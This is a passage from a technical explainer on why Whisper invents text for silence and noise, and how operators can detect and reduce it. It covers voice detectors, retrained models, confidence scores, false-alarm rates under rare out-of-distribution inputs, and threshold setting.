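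The three numbers do little better on recordings with speech. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used 3,611 transcripts of company earnings calls. Human annotators found invented text in 858 of them. A classifier trained on Whisper's three numbers had an F1 score of 23.6%, while flagging every transcript in the collection would score about 38%. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of faulty transcripts caught. It depends on the threshold for flagging a transcript, so a badly chosen threshold may explain part of the shortfall.

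A classifier that used the decoder's hidden vectors reached 62.1% on the test recordings. It needed labeled examples of invented text, so it is a wrong-answer detector rather than an OOD detector. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) also found that simple classifiers on hidden vectors could separate a recognizer's good transcripts from badly degraded ones.

The retries may also explain why transcripts in the AphasiaBank study changed between runs, which surprised Koenecke and colleagues because they had set the temperature to 0. If the service used the same retries as the released code, a segment that failed a check would get a randomly sampled transcript. In that case, their method mostly found inventions that had already failed a check once, and missed those that Whisper produced with high confidence in both runs.

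### A voice detector before the model

An operator can instead check the audio before Whisper receives it. A voice activity detector is a small separate model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, and the system sends only those parts to Whisper.

Barański and colleagues tested this on clear speech with noise added before it, after it, or both. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, so it can exceed 100% when a system adds many words.

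| Method | Transcripts with detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero voice detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then removing loops and phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The choice of detector matters. The zeros in the last two rows mean little, because the researchers detected inventions by looking for the same loops and phrases that this method deletes. Silero does better on word error rate, which is a fairer comparison.

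The phrase list works because Whisper often invents the same phrases. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected from recordings without speech. But people also say "thank you", so the researchers left common expressions off their deletion list.

Silero did much worse on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds. Wang and colleagues report that its fifth version was only 61% accurate there, so up to about 40% of similar noises could still reach Whisper. A voice detector also screens out only non-speech, so it would pass clear speech in a language that Whisper transcribes badly.

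Some services make this check optional. Cloudflare, which hosts a version of Whisper, offers a voice detector but leaves it off by default.

### Is silence out-of-distribution?

Radford and colleagues included segments without speech in the training data for Whisper, a speech recognizer, though at a reduced rate, and trained the model to mark them with the no-speech token. A detector that compares new audio with the training audio could therefore be right to accept silence as in-distribution.

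Some of these segments probably had the wrong text, since Radford and colleagues found many incomplete or badly aligned transcripts when they inspected the data. If an online video ends with music while its subtitles thank the audience, the model learns that "thanks for watching" can be a transcript of music. The high probability it assigns to that phrase then matches the training data, so perplexity does not flag the phrase as unusual.

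The released code may make this worse. In training, a silent segment normally led to the no-speech token and then to the end of the transcript. The code reads that token's probability but doesn't let the model output it, and then supplies the language and transcription tokens. In the training data, those tokens may have followed silence mainly where someone had attached text to a silent segment. The silent audio would then resemble the training data, but silence combined with an instruction to transcribe would be rare there or usually mislabeled.

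Testing this would require the original training data, which OpenAI has not released, but one result is at least consistent with it. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, trained Whisper on silent clips paired with a language token and an empty transcript, the combination that the original data may have lacked. The model then invented text on silence much less often.

### Repairs and newer models

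The table compares three ways of repairing Whisper large-v3. Wang and colleagues retrained three of the 20 attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) in each decoder layer. Aparin and colleagues shifted the encoder's hidden vectors while the model ran, without changing its weights. Zolkepli retrained the model on noise paired with empty transcripts and on synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent.

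| Repair | Test audio | Inventions, before and after | Word error rate on clear English, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three retrained heads | City sounds | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Shifted hidden vectors | City sounds | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% |
| Noise and spoken phrases | Room noise, 42 clips | 61.9% → 2.4% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

Testing only in English misses some of the added errors. Shifting the vectors raised the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings from 9.3% to 59.9%. Zolkepli's version raised the average character error rate over 58 languages from 30.5% to 39.8%.

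Training on noise alone can also make a model output nothing when people speak. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder this way, the rate of invented text fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate rose to 100%. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper whose training data included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of phrases that people might really say, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Adding the spoken phrases to the training data raised recovery to 82.7% in Zolkepli's best version.

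OpenAI reports that, in an internal test with background noise and silence, a newer transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than the earlier GPT-4o-transcribe models. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API* identifies the newer model as a version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe from December 2025. If Whisper v2 produced 100 hallucinations in this test, the earlier models produced about 33 and the new one about 10. These relative figures do not show how often the new model still writes text for noise.

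In July 2026, OpenAI published *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe*, a guide to switching to two more replacements. But Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month in 2026, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open competitor.

Recognizers from other developers have the same problem. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, compared with 29.3% for Funasr-ASR and 4.5% for the paper's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is.

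### What an operator can see

The detectors an operator can use depend on what the provider returns. Each row of the table adds to the options in the rows above it.

| What the operator receives | Detectors this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Comparing several outputs; a separate model that checks the input |
| Probability of each token written | Perplexity |
| Probabilities of the top 20 tokens at each step | Maximum softmax probability; a rough estimate of entropy |
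| Probabilities of all tokens | Exact entropy; RAINPROOF |
| Raw logits | Energy; MaxLogit |
| Hidden vectors and weights | Mahalanobis distance; AP-OOD; the TV score; the closeness and boundary scores |

An operator cannot compute the energy score even from a full list of probabilities, because probabilities do not preserve the overall level of the logits. RAINPROOF also uses the probabilities of unlikely tokens, so a list of the top 20 tokens is not enough to compute it.

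The likelihood ratio for fine-tuned models does not fit in the table because it requires both versions of the model to score the same text, and the probabilities of newly written tokens do not provide both scores.

OpenAI's hosted Whisper gives operators partial access to the model. The sample response in OpenAI's *Create transcription* contains a mean log-probability and a compression ratio for each segment. One sentence about a beach has a mean log-probability of −0.286 (a perplexity of 1.33) and a compression ratio of 1.24. An operator can apply stricter thresholds to these numbers but cannot tell from the mean log-probability which word was doubtful.

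Anyone who downloads Whisper can use every row of the table, though the software that runs the model may leave some out. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has no settings for any of Whisper's three thresholds. Operators who move to a different model or server should therefore find out which values the new setup still returns and which checks it still runs.

### When most flags are false

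Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1% of them OOD, and its detector accepts 95% of normal requests and 4.67% of OOD ones, the average for AP-OOD on the news summarizer. The detector would flag 49,500 normal requests and about 9,530 OOD ones.

- Of 990,000 normal requests, it flags 5%, or 49,500.
- Of 10,000 OOD requests, it flags 95.33%, or 9,533.

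Only 9,533 of the 59,033 flags are right, or about 16%. The result depends heavily on how common OOD requests are.

| Share of requests that are OOD | Normal requests flagged | OOD requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49,950 | 953 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 49,500 | 9,533 | 16.1% |
| 10% | 45,000 | 95,330 | 67.9% |

Catching more OOD requests would barely make the detector's alarms more reliable. Even if it caught all 10,000 at the same threshold, only 16.8% of the requests it stopped would be OOD, because it would still stop 5% of normal requests.

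A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs. In the translation experiments, the Rényi score caught 34.5% of foreign-language sentences at a threshold that passed 99% of familiar ones. If 1% of a million requests were foreign-language sentences, it would raise 9,900 false alarms and 3,450 correct ones, so about 26% of its alarms would be correct.

The hidden-vector classifier of Jasiński and colleagues caught 66.7% of the faulty transcripts in their test recordings, and 58.1% of the transcripts it flagged were faulty. These figures, together with its overall accuracy, imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 9% of sound transcripts. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same in a service where 1.4% of transcripts contain invented speech, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

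### Setting a threshold from normal inputs

An operator can control the false-alarm rate without any OOD examples by setting the threshold so that a fixed share of normal inputs passes. The accuracy depends on the sample of normal inputs used to set the threshold, which should contain only inputs the detector has not used as references.

Suppose the operator scores 99 normal inputs and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest score. A new normal input's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

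That 5% is an average over possible samples. With only 99 inputs, the rate for a particular threshold could easily be from 2% to 10%. With 9,999 inputs, it would usually be within half a percentage point of 5%. Both ranges hold only if later normal inputs resemble the sample, so the operator should repeat the procedure when the users, the model or the task changes.

Logs that contain a few unnoticed OOD requests are usually good enough for setting a detection threshold. If 1% of the sample is OOD and the detector catches nearly all of it, a threshold that flags 5% of the sample flags about 4.1% of the normal requests.

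Thresholds copied from another model are less reliable. With Whisper's standard settings, the small model accepted 67.0% of the city sounds as speech, and large-v3 accepted 95.2%. A single threshold for several tasks can also fail if scores on normal inputs differ between tasks, but the operator can then set one for each task.

To estimate how many OOD inputs the detector will miss, an operator has to test it on OOD inputs. For Whisper, these can be recordings of empty rooms, machinery and music. The operator should also check that Whisper still transcribes quiet speech. The results depend heavily on the choice of recordings. Zolkepli searched for failures in two collections that both draw on YouTube, and kept 54.7% of clips from one and 0.41% from the other, whose makers had already cut the audio down to speech.

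### After a flag

After a flag, Whisper tries again or, if it also detects silence, leaves the segment out. Other systems can tell the user that they are withholding output, give a warning, or pass the input to a person or another model.

Abstaining suits cases where a wrong output does more harm than a missing one. Even when the detector correctly identifies unfamiliar inputs, filtering them out can lower the quality of the remaining outputs, as it did with the medical translations. Selective generation therefore also uses predicted quality. A transcriber that abstains should mark the gap, since a reader of a medical note cannot otherwise tell whether the patient was silent or the system dropped a sentence.

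A warning keeps the text available and lets the user judge it. But if only 16% of warnings are right, users may learn to ignore them. Warnings are more useful when the user can check the output quickly, for example by clicking on a flagged sentence to hear the recording.

Reviewing all 59,033 flags in the example above by hand would take nearly 2,000 hours at two minutes each. A second automatic check can shorten the list. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct flags, reviewers would receive 4,950 false alarms and about 8,580 correct flags, so about 63% of the flags they reviewed would be correct.

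This works only if the second model fails on different inputs from the first. Zolkepli used large-v3 to collect 4,421 real recordings on which it wrote words although a voice detector found no speech. Two other OpenAI versions of Whisper, which weren't used to choose the recordings, also wrote words for every one of them. Checking whether a second Whisper model also wrote words would therefore have offered little protection. A second model was more useful against loops. The smaller turbo version got stuck repeating itself on only 17.2% of the clips where large-v3 did.
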